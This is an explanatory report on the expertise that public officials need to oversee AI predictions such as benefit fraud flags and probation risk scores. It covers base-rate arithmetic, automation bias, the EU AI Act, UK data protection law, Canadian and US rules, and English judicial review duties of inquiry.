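# Do Officials Need Specialised Expertise to Supervise AI Predictions and Avoid Liability?

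## What does an official do with an AI prediction, and what kinds of expertise could help?

In public administration, an AI prediction is a score, class or recommendation that a computer system produces about a person's case from patterns in past cases. Benefit offices use predictions to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, probation services use them to estimate who will reoffend, and immigration departments use similar tools to sort visa applications. In most of these settings, an official (a person who decides individual cases for a public body) still makes the decision. The official also has to oversee the tool, which means noticing when a prediction is wrong and overriding it. Some statutes now specify what an overseer must know.

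Much government automation involves no prediction. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, contrasts simple "if A, then B" programs, such as a check on whether a pensioner qualifies for help with electricity bills, with AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data. An official can check the simple program by reading the rule and the facts. A learned prediction is harder to check because it rests on how often past cases with similar features turned out a certain way. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems more finely. Among those that learn from data, it separates "glass-box" systems, whose logic a person can inspect, from "black-box" systems, whose logic is hard to inspect.

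### From data to a signed decision

The British fraud check on Universal Credit advances is the easiest example to follow from start to finish. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. The DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It has used a machine-learning model to screen requests since May 2022, saving an estimated £4.4 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

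DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record that the department published in December 2025, sets out the steps. DWP trained the model on past requests for advances whose outcomes it knew. When a new request comes in, the Universal Credit system passes the claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the model flags claimants who score above it for staff to review, as the barristers' magazine *Counsel* describes. An employee then looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the advance. The claimant can appeal against a refusal or ask again, and a refusal does not automatically mean that the underlying benefit claim fails.

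The employee who decides on a request does not see the model's score. DWP does not tell the employee that the model made the referral, and it mixes in some low-risk requests picked at random, so a referral alone is weak evidence that a request is high-risk. The department entered "N/A" under "required training", which is consistent with this design, because an official who never sees a prediction does not have to interpret one. Supervising the model falls instead to whoever sets the threshold and studies the results.

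The official's decisions still affect the tool, though. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, the department counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment. If employees refuse honest claimants whom the model flagged, its measured performance goes up. Because DWP trains the model on past outcomes, the next version may learn the same mistake.

Probation officers in England and Wales see the score when they assess a person's risk. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) explains the method in the March 2026 version of its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020). The officer answers questions about the person's circumstances, such as housing, drug use and temper control, and an algorithm uses the answers, age and criminal record to calculate the percentage chance of a proven reoffence within two years. The officer starts from that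 percentage, weighs what makes harm more or less likely in this person's life, considers how soon it could happen, and assigns one of four risk levels.

The officer supplies some of the inputs to the prediction as well as acting on the output. Prisoners have complained about bad inputs, such as files that list the wrong offences, according to the campaign group Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, which counted 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. The officer has to interpret a percentage whether or not the assessment system counts as AI, which is disputed. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, class it as actuarial, while HMPPS writes that instruments of this type use "statistical or machine learning algorithms".

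*Uses of technology across the department*, published by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists the several ways IRCC uses software. For some electronic travel authorisations, software gives the final approval. This is a solely automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement, but the software follows rules that officers wrote and makes no predictions. For overseas visitor visas, software that draws partly on data analytics can find a routine applicant eligible, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Other tools only sort files and assign them to officers. An arrangement in which a system gives a prediction and an official makes the decision is usually called decision support.

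The boundary is less clear than these labels suggest. IRCC (2022) stressed that only an officer can refuse a visa and that the system never recommends refusal. But in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, refused applicants complain that they often cannot tell whether automated sorting was used on their file. DWP likewise writes that its model makes no automated decisions. This is true of refusals, but the same record mentions requests that the department approves automatically, and officials will never see most of the fraudulent ones.

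### What a flag is worth

Tools of this sort make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an honest claim that the tool flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it misses. How often a flag is right depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and the tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

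| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, about 25%, are fraudulent. The tool is 16 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (80% against 5%), but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so the odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent are 16 to 49. With the same tool, 64% of flags would be right if 10% of all claims were fraudulent, and about 7% if only 0.5% were.

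An official who has heard that the tool "catches 80% of fraud" will easily take a flag to mean an 80% chance of fraud, and so will wrongly suspect 490 honest people. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* makes the same mistake when it explains a reoffending tool's sensitivity of 77% as 77 reoffenders among every 100 prisoners rated medium or high risk. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had flagged. An overall accuracy figure can mislead too. The tool in the example classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly, nearly 95%, but a tool that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

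Officials can just as easily trust a flag too little. An official who learns that three in four flags are false might start approving flagged claims without checking them. But a flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, which justifies checking the documents, though not refusing payment without checking them. The official may also count the same fact twice. If the score was high because of a recent change of address, for example, finding that change in the file adds no further evidence of fraud. An unflagged claim may still be fraudulent, since 40 of the 200 frauds were not flagged.

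Reoffending scores are a real example of the same difficulty. HMPPS starts its "Very High" band for serious reoffending at a two-year probability of 6.9%. Of 100 people with exactly that score, about 93 should have no proven serious reoffence within two years. But the score is also more than four times the average for the community caseload, which was about 1.6% in June 2023. An officer will overestimate the danger if given only the label, and may dismiss it if given only the percentage. HMPPS tells staff to pay attention to scores above the average, particularly those over 3%.

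DWP publishes less about its fraud flag. The department found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent advances as a random sample, but it is unclear from that ratio what share of flags is correct. If fraud is rare, most flags could still be wrong. DWP's estimate of fraud and error on advances, between £0 and £60 million, is too wide to settle the question.

Flags are also more likely to be correct for some groups of claimants than for others. DWP found that the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and that referrals of the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. If a quarter of the flags on the younger group were correct, about one in seven would be correct for the older group. DWP responded by retraining the model, and judged it reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime.

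### Three kinds of expertise

"Expertise" can mean three different things here, and each answers a different question about the flag.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the field the decision belongs to, such as housing law or child protection. Officials use it to judge whether a particular claimant is committing fraud. An experienced benefits officer knows which documents settle a doubt about identity, which odd-looking household arrangements are lawful, and what the law requires before a refusal.

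AI competence means knowing enough about a particular system's purpose, error rates and limits to use its predictions properly. It helps the official decide how much weight to give the flag, and it doesn't require programming. The official in the worked example needs to know the 25% figure and roughly where it comes from. A probation officer needs to know that the serious-reoffending score does not cover child neglect or extremist offending, and that HMPPS lacks the data to say how well the score predicts newer offences such as non-fatal strangulation.

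Technical expertise is the ability to build, test or audit AI systems, as a data scientist can. Someone with this expertise can find out whether the 80% and the 5% were correct in the first place, whether they still hold after fraudsters change their methods, and why a model refers so many people in their late fifties.

HMPPS divides the work roughly this way. Ministry of Justice analysts build the predictors and test them on large samples of people whom they follow for two years, the written guidance covers how to read the scores, and the officer assesses the person. One kind of knowledge probably can't replace another. A data scientist can establish that a quarter of a tool's flags are right without knowing which ones. An experienced benefits officer can investigate every flagged claim well and still not notice that the tool refers older claimants on weak evidence, because the pattern shows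 only across thousands of cases.

Hiring a data scientist does not make every AI system intelligible. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, describes three forms of opacity: the owner may conceal the workings to protect intellectual property, only people who read code may be able to understand them, or they may be too complex for any human to follow. Technical staff solve the second problem because they can read the code, but their expertise does little about secrecy or complexity.

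McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that challenging an AI output may take technical expertise that probation practitioners do not have. That seems right for challenges to the system as a whole. But an officer who wants to depart from the score in a single case mostly needs to know something important about the person, and to know that the formula left it out. This takes domain expertise and a modest amount of AI competence.

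### Automation bias

An official may have all the knowledge the task requires but fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues attribute this bias to an assumption that automated systems are more accurate or objective than human judgement, and they expect high workloads to make it worse. Experiments can test whether domain expertise protects against automation bias.

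The same authors report that in a high-risk case, an officer may feel unable to depart from the score because doing so could bring organisational or reputational trouble. This is easy to mistake for automation bias, but the officer may have judged the tool's reliability accurately and be following the score to protect themselves. More training would probably not change that, and liability rules may be part of the cause.

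Officials show bias when they follow the tool despite good reason in the file not to, but agreeing with it is not in itself a sign of bias. HMPPS tells staff that overriding actuarial scores in cases with domestic abuse concerns usually makes predictions of reoffending less accurate. DWP's remedy for bias is to hide the prediction from the employee, who can then defer only to the fact that the case was referred. However, this also prevents the employee from using a high score when it is right.

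### What "liability" can mean

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues ask who answers for a harmful decision that an AI system influenced: the practitioner who followed the system, the organisation that deployed it or the developers who designed it. That depends on what "answering" involves, which can be three different things for a public body and its officials.

A court may annul the decision. In England, it does this through judicial review, examining whether the decision-maker followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. The court does not consider the merits, as Sales explains. If it annuls the decision, an official may have to take it again, but nobody necessarily has to pay anything. Sales suggests that where a public authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and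 require a human official to retake it.

The public body may have to pay compensation. Annulling a decision gives no money to the people it harmed. A family that missed a rent payment because of a false positive may want money as well as a fresh decision, and the victim of an offender whose risk the probation service underestimated may want money too.

Or the official may suffer personally, by paying damages or facing discipline at work. In English law this is easy to confuse with annulment because, as Sales recounts, English public law developed to control individual officials rather than the state as a whole. A court can therefore make an order against an office-holder who faces no personal loss.

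Suppose an official refuses an honest claimant without opening the file because they believe a flag means an 80% chance of fraud. A court might well annul the refusal, but the department would not necessarily owe the claimant damages, nor would the official necessarily face formal discipline or personal liability.

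## What do statutes require the human overseer to know?

The main laws on AI oversight place duties on the organisations that supply and use AI tools. None of them punishes an official personally for taking a flag to mean an 80% chance of fraud. They describe the human overseer in a few words, such as "competence" or "meaningful", and how much an official has to know depends on how one reads those words.

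The longest description of what an overseer must know is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. The British tools described above fall outside the Act because the UK has left the EU, but they can be used to test what its wording would mean in practice.

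### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops or supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mostly covers the provider's duties. It requires the provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The first ability is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. In the worked example, an overseer would need to know that the tool misses one fraud in five and that three flags in four are wrong. This is AI competence, and a short briefing could probably supply it. Monitoring, which under the Article includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", is harder because a single caseload rarely reveals these problems. Either somebody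 must show the official the aggregate figures or the public body must give this part of oversight to someone else. The Article refers to overseers in the plural and does not require one person to have all five abilities.

The second ability is to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is easy to meet, because the provider only has to make awareness possible.

Third, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A probation officer would not meet this requirement if they thought a "Very High" band meant more than a 50% chance of a serious reoffence, because the band starts at 6.9%.

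The fourth ability is to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output. This requires domain expertise, although the Article never mentions it. A benefits officer, for example, cannot sensibly override a fraud flag without it. The officer also needs the employer's permission to override, which no provider can build into the software.

The last is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a button or something similar. A stop button suits an insulin pump better than a tool that scores claims for fraud. For the fraud tool, stopping the system presumably means being able to suspend the scores and sort the claims by hand.

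AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, groups the five differently, placing the first and third under understanding the system and the other three under autonomy from it. Automation bias fits under autonomy to the extent that an official who defers to the system by habit has little real freedom to override it. One of the guide's two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid. The guide also refers to a European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025. The Article itself requires only that oversight be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and does not specify how many hours of training are enough or what error rate an overseer may have.

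Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But the second check adds almost nothing if both people are misled by the same photographs. Checking separately makes shared mistakes less likely but can't guarantee independence, since the two may have had the same training and seen the same match score.

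The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are the areas in which public bodies have most reason to use remote identification. The Act contains no two-person rule for predictions about benefits or reoffending.

### "Competence, training and authority"

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). For a benefits tool, the deployer is the benefits authority.

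The provision lists competence and training separately, so a course certificate would not be enough if the official still misread the scores. A junior caseworker who needs a manager's agreement to depart from the tool lacks "authority". "Support" is the least discussed of the four requirements, but it could matter a lot. It plausibly includes time to read the file and access to somebody who can answer technical questions. If so, the official does not need to know everything that oversight requires, as long as they can reach a colleague who does.

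The word "necessary" ties the required level of competence to the task. Recital 91, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this competence includes in particular an adequate level of AI literacy. Cabral (2025) reads the Act as requiring more of overseers than of other staff: an overseer needs specialised knowledge of the particular system, while colleagues need a more general understanding of the AI that their organisation uses. This reading fits the five abilities well, because a general course about AI does not equip anyone to interpret a specific risk score. But "specialised" here means knowing how one tool behaves, which requires much less expertise than building or auditing it.

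Other parts of Article 26 do require technical skills, and they place the duty on the public body as a whole. If the body controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. A caseworker can report that something looks odd, but somebody else will usually have to establish whether the data are representative. Article 26(3) lets the body, as deployer, organise its own staff for this.

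A public body still has these duties when an official makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that systems used for profiling cannot rely on this exemption. Most scores that predict what a person will do are profiling.

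Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance checklist from myctrl.tools. Turnover means little for a welfare agency, however, and Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide how far its regulators may fine public authorities. Some countries may not allow such fines at all. Any fine falls on the organisation, and the Act has no penalty for an individual overseer who lacked the necessary competence.

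None of the Annex III duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a system was on the market or in service before December 2027, its providers and public-sector deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to its design makes the duties apply sooner.

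This grace period applies to a system's type and model. If one agency lawfully starts using a fraud tool in November 2027, another could adopt the same unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 before Article 26(2) applies to its overseers. It is less clear whether the grace period still applies if the provider retrains the model every year, because the Omnibus refers to significant changes in design but does not settle whether new training data can count as one.

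### What the 2026 amendment did to AI literacy

Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 4 of the AI Act covers providers and deployers of any AI system. It has applied since February 2025. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

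The Omnibus replaced this in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". They should still consider what staff already know, the context, and the people on whom they will use the system. Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The old version set a target, although "best extent" softened it and nobody had defined "sufficient". Under the new version, a public body that offers a reasonable course has probably complied even if half the staff still misread the scores afterwards. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls this a "softer, means-based duty". It could have been softer still, since the firm says that keeping a duty on providers and deployers was contrary to the Commission's original proposal.

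The practical loss is probably modest. AESIA had already published answers stating that the original Article 4 created no obligation to measure employees' knowledge of AI, and a duty to reach a sufficient level was difficult to enforce without a duty to check whether anyone had reached it. The European Union's legislators justified the change by pointing to the burden on providers and deployers, particularly smaller enterprises. That reason fits public administration poorly, since the same relaxation also benefits bodies as large as a national welfare ministry.

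The amendment also kept the separate requirement that overseers be competent. Once the high-risk duties apply, a benefits authority will not be able to answer a complaint about an incompetent overseer by showing that it supported AI literacy in general. The weakened literacy duty matters more for officials who use AI outside the high-risk categories, and for everyone in the years before Article 26(2) takes effect.

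Even the softer duty might have consequences for liability. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the amended article requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results, and it recommends keeping records of training. The suggested training starts with the basics of data and AI, then covers the particular systems in use, and then material for specific roles. An official who decides on fraud flags would need to reach at least the second stage.

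### When human involvement is "meaningful"

European data protection law addresses competence indirectly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software alone makes about people when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Such decisions are allowed only with safeguards, and only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply if a human is genuinely involved in the decision, so whether it applies depends largely on whether the human understood enough for that involvement to be genuine.

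The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that the reform moves the law "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

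Law enforcement bodies have a parallel rule, which probably applies to probation scores. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, uses the same test of meaningful human involvement and treats a legal effect as significant only if it is adverse. The current wording has been fully in force since February 2026.

The UK definition does not mention competence; that idea comes from the regulators. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, the EU's body of national regulators, as requiring a reviewer with the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* retains the competence criterion after the reform. Its test is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

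The most detailed account is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter it
- be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks"
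- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should record what the reviewer did. It should also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

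"Logic" is the most demanding word on that list. A workable reading is that the reviewer should know which information the system uses, roughly how it affects the score and where the score is unreliable. A trained caseworker can learn this without being able to read code. The ICO can hardly have meant a stricter reading, which would disqualify every reviewer of a black-box model and make every decision that relied on the model solely automated, however carefully an official had read the file.

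The ICO also published this guidance only as a draft, for consultation, in March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the regulator's products on this subject as "forthcoming". Until the final versions appear, public bodies have a fairly clear indication of what the regulator expects, but a court may interpret the statute differently.

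The British check on benefit advances fits these criteria awkwardly. DWP hides the score from the employee who decides, so training in the model's logic would not help them decide the case. Yet this employee arguably exercises more independent judgement than one who sees a score and tries to resist it. In an example in the ICO draft, an automated system flags an employee's lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, which supports treating refusals as human decisions.

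The ICO lists both approving and refusing access to a benefit among decisions with legal effects. If the model's score leads to payment and no employee looks at the request, the approval may well be a solely automated significant decision, although the claimant has little reason to complain.

### Why a competent reviewer is worth having

These definitions give public bodies a reason to employ competent reviewers that has little to do with accuracy, since doing so can spare them the safeguards in Article 22C. When a solely automated decision has significant effects, that article entitles the person to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. If a competent official is meaningfully involved from the start, the body does not owe these safeguards, though the claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal.

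This seems fair if the review is real, because a person whose case an informed official has properly examined has less need of a right to request human review afterwards. But if nobody investigates, the body gets the same legal benefit from a reviewer who clicks "agree" 300 times a day. An outsider will find it difficult to tell the two kinds of review apart, because both leave a human name on the file. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

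A body that gets this wrong can be fined heavily. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for taking automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* calls it the second-largest penalty ever under the GDPR. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the Dutch authority's deputy chair said that Uber had deactivated accounts without warning or human involvement. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal. A public body is unlikely to be fined on this scale, but it may well face the same dispute over whether its reviewers played any part in its decisions.

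EU law has made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a human. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to grant credit. On that reasoning, a welfare authority cannot rely only on an official's signature to show that a person made the decision. If officials nearly always follow the score, the score may be the decision. Their competence is then part of the evidence that the score did not settle the outcome.

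The UK reform may have reduced the incentive to keep a human reviewer. A body that does not use sensitive data no longer has to fit a narrow exception before it automates a decision, so it can drop the reviewer and provide the safeguards instead, which may be cheaper. If the office in the worked example automatically refused all 650 flagged claims and one claimant in ten objected, officials would read 65 files instead of 650. About 490 of the people refused would be honest, and most of them might never ask for human review.

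A disability benefits office is more restricted in doing this because it uses health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, it would generally need a law that requires or authorises the automated decision, together with a condition of substantial public interest.

Competent human involvement therefore has different effects under the GDPR and the AI Act. It takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system under the AI Act stays high-risk whoever makes the decision, and the Act also requires that the human overseer be competent. A European benefits authority that trains its reviewers well could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR but would still have to comply with Article 26 of the AI Act.

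### Canada and the United States

Canada ties the required competence to the seriousness of the decision. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who do. It has bound federal departments since 2019, and the Board has revised it several times. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to Level IV for decisions with lasting, irreversible ones.

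The directive requires no training at Level I. At Level II, the department must have documentation on the system's design and functions. At Level III, staff must also complete training courses, and a human must make the final decision at this level and above. At Level IV, the courses must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff have taken them. This scale is the most concrete in any of these texts, but it measures attendance, so an officer could finish every course without being able to tell what share of the tool's flags are right.

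The directive's peer review requirements also increase with a system's impact. For Levels II and III, the department must either consult at least one qualified expert, for example from a university, another public institution or a specialist contractor, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level IV requires at least two experts. The reviewers examine the system before it goes live and take no part in individual cases. Canada therefore requires technical expertise from the reviewers, while the deciding official only has to take the training.

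The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs US federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect. Agencies must ensure that the operators of such systems are adequately trained and assessed to interpret the output and manage the risks, and must provide suitable human oversight. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. That sanction suits a public body better than a fine, although the agency largely polices itself.

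New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, defined meaningful human review in terms similar to the ICO's. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have authority to change the decision. State agencies could not use covered systems without such review. An amendment in early 2025 appears to have reduced the act mainly to an inventory of state AI systems and disclosure of tools that agencies use in employment decisions. The definition is still useful drafting, but it is doubtful whether it now binds officials who decide on benefits.

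California's rules on automated decision-making technology, much like the GDPR's, do not apply when a competent human is sufficiently involved in the decision. The state's privacy regulator made the rules under California's consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside this definition if a human knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The privacy law applies to businesses, so these rules do not govern a state benefits office. They would matter to an official mainly as a guide, or where a private contractor makes the decision.

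### Which expertise each text requires

| Text | Who must be competent | In what | To what level | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Its limits and outputs, automation bias, when to override or stop | "Necessary" for the task | Fine on the organisation; member states decide how far this covers public bodies |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people who verify a biometric match | Checking the identification | "Necessary" for the task | As above |
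| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | AI literacy | No set level | Penalties under national law |
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidance | A reviewer who is to count as meaningful involvement | Weighing and interpreting the recommendation | Enough to go against it | The decision counts as solely automated; possible fine |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C, with the ICO's draft | The same | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | "Suitably trained and qualified" | The safeguards apply; possible fine |
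| Canada's directive | Federal staff; outside experts for peer review | The system's design and functions | Rises over four impact levels | Administrative measures against the department or staff |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | Interpreting the output and managing risks | Adequate for the system | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
| New York's LOADinG Act, as first signed | Reviewers in state agencies | The system's risks, limitations and functions | Trained to use it | No penalty aimed at the reviewer |
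| California's rules | Reviewers in businesses | Interpreting and using the output | Enough to make or change the decision | The business must meet the full duties; possible fine |

Every provision in the table requires some AI competence, though Article 4 requires only that organisations support it. The provisions barely mention domain expertise. The drafters may have assumed that a benefits officer knows benefits law, which is reasonable if the officer is an experienced caseworker but less so if a public body hires cheaper staff only to confirm scores. The provisions on overriding a prediction and weighing other relevant information make little sense unless the reviewer knows the field, so a court could read a requirement for domain expertise into them. But a public body that looked only at the wording could spend its whole training budget on teaching staff about the tool.

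No text requires the deciding official to have technical expertise. The ICO's reference to "logic" comes closest to doing so, but only if read strictly. Canada's rules call for that expertise in peer reviewers, and the AI Act calls for it in the provider and in whoever monitors the system for the deployer.

The texts also contain very little about proving an overseer's knowledge. M-25-21 mentions assessing operators, and Canada verifies training attendance at its highest level, but none specifies a test an overseer must pass. An official can therefore satisfy the statute while believing that a flag means an 80% chance of fraud. A judge could nonetheless find the official's refusal unlawful under the common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, which does not depend on any of these definitions.

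## What must an official find out before a court will accept reliance on a prediction?

A claimant in England or Wales who thinks an official relied too heavily on a prediction may be able to apply for judicial review, but must normally use any right of appeal to a tribunal first. The court reviews how the official reached the decision rather than whether it was the right one. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) lists several faults that can make a decision unlawful, such as ignoring a relevant matter, letting somebody else decide, or treating a policy as binding when the statute gave the official a choice. An official who refuses every flagged claim without opening the file could commit all three. If the court annuls the refusal, the public body may refuse the same claimant again, as long as it decides properly.

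Officials must also take reasonable steps to get the information that a decision requires before they make it. Of the grounds of review, this one bears most directly on what officials know.

### The *Tameside* duty

The leading case on this duty of inquiry is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In 1975 the education minister approved Tameside council's plan to abolish its five grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability. The opposition campaigned to keep them and won control of the council in May 1976. About 3,000 children were changing schools that year, and the new council had until September to fill 240 selective places. It planned to choose pupils using reports, records and interviews, but teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister could intervene if he was "satisfied" that a council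 was acting unreasonably, and on 11 June he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan.

The judges ruled against the minister. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the two questions that one of them, Lord Diplock, thought the court should ask. The first was whether the minister had asked himself the right question. The statute required him to consider whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all, so it was not enough to doubt that the selection procedure would be satisfactory. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

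The minister had expert help. Another of the judges, Lord Wilberforce, accepted that courts should not lightly override the opinion of a minister with "a strong and expert department". But the minister still lost, because his decision rested on the wrong question and he lacked a crucial fact. He told Parliament in August that he accepted the ruling "without any reservations", according to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates. His order lost its effect, and the council could keep its grammar schools.

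Both questions apply to a fraud flag. If the statute makes payment depend on this claimant's circumstances, an official who asks whether the claim looks like past frauds has asked the wrong question. Even an official who asks the right question has not taken reasonable steps to answer it if they refuse the claim without reading the documents.

### How much inquiry is enough

Later cases made the duty less demanding than it may sound. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), people who claimed kinship with Richard III argued unsuccessfully that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. As Huq explains, the public body primarily decides what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. Lawyers call this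 standard *Wednesbury*, after an earlier case. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had refused migrants permission to settle because their tax returns did not match the earnings in their visa applications. The court restated the principle that the wider a public body's discretion, the more important it is for that body to have the relevant information. It also held that officials who suspected dishonesty should have told the applicants and considered their explanations. A fraud flag raises a similar suspicion, and asking the claimant about it is often the easiest way to inquire.

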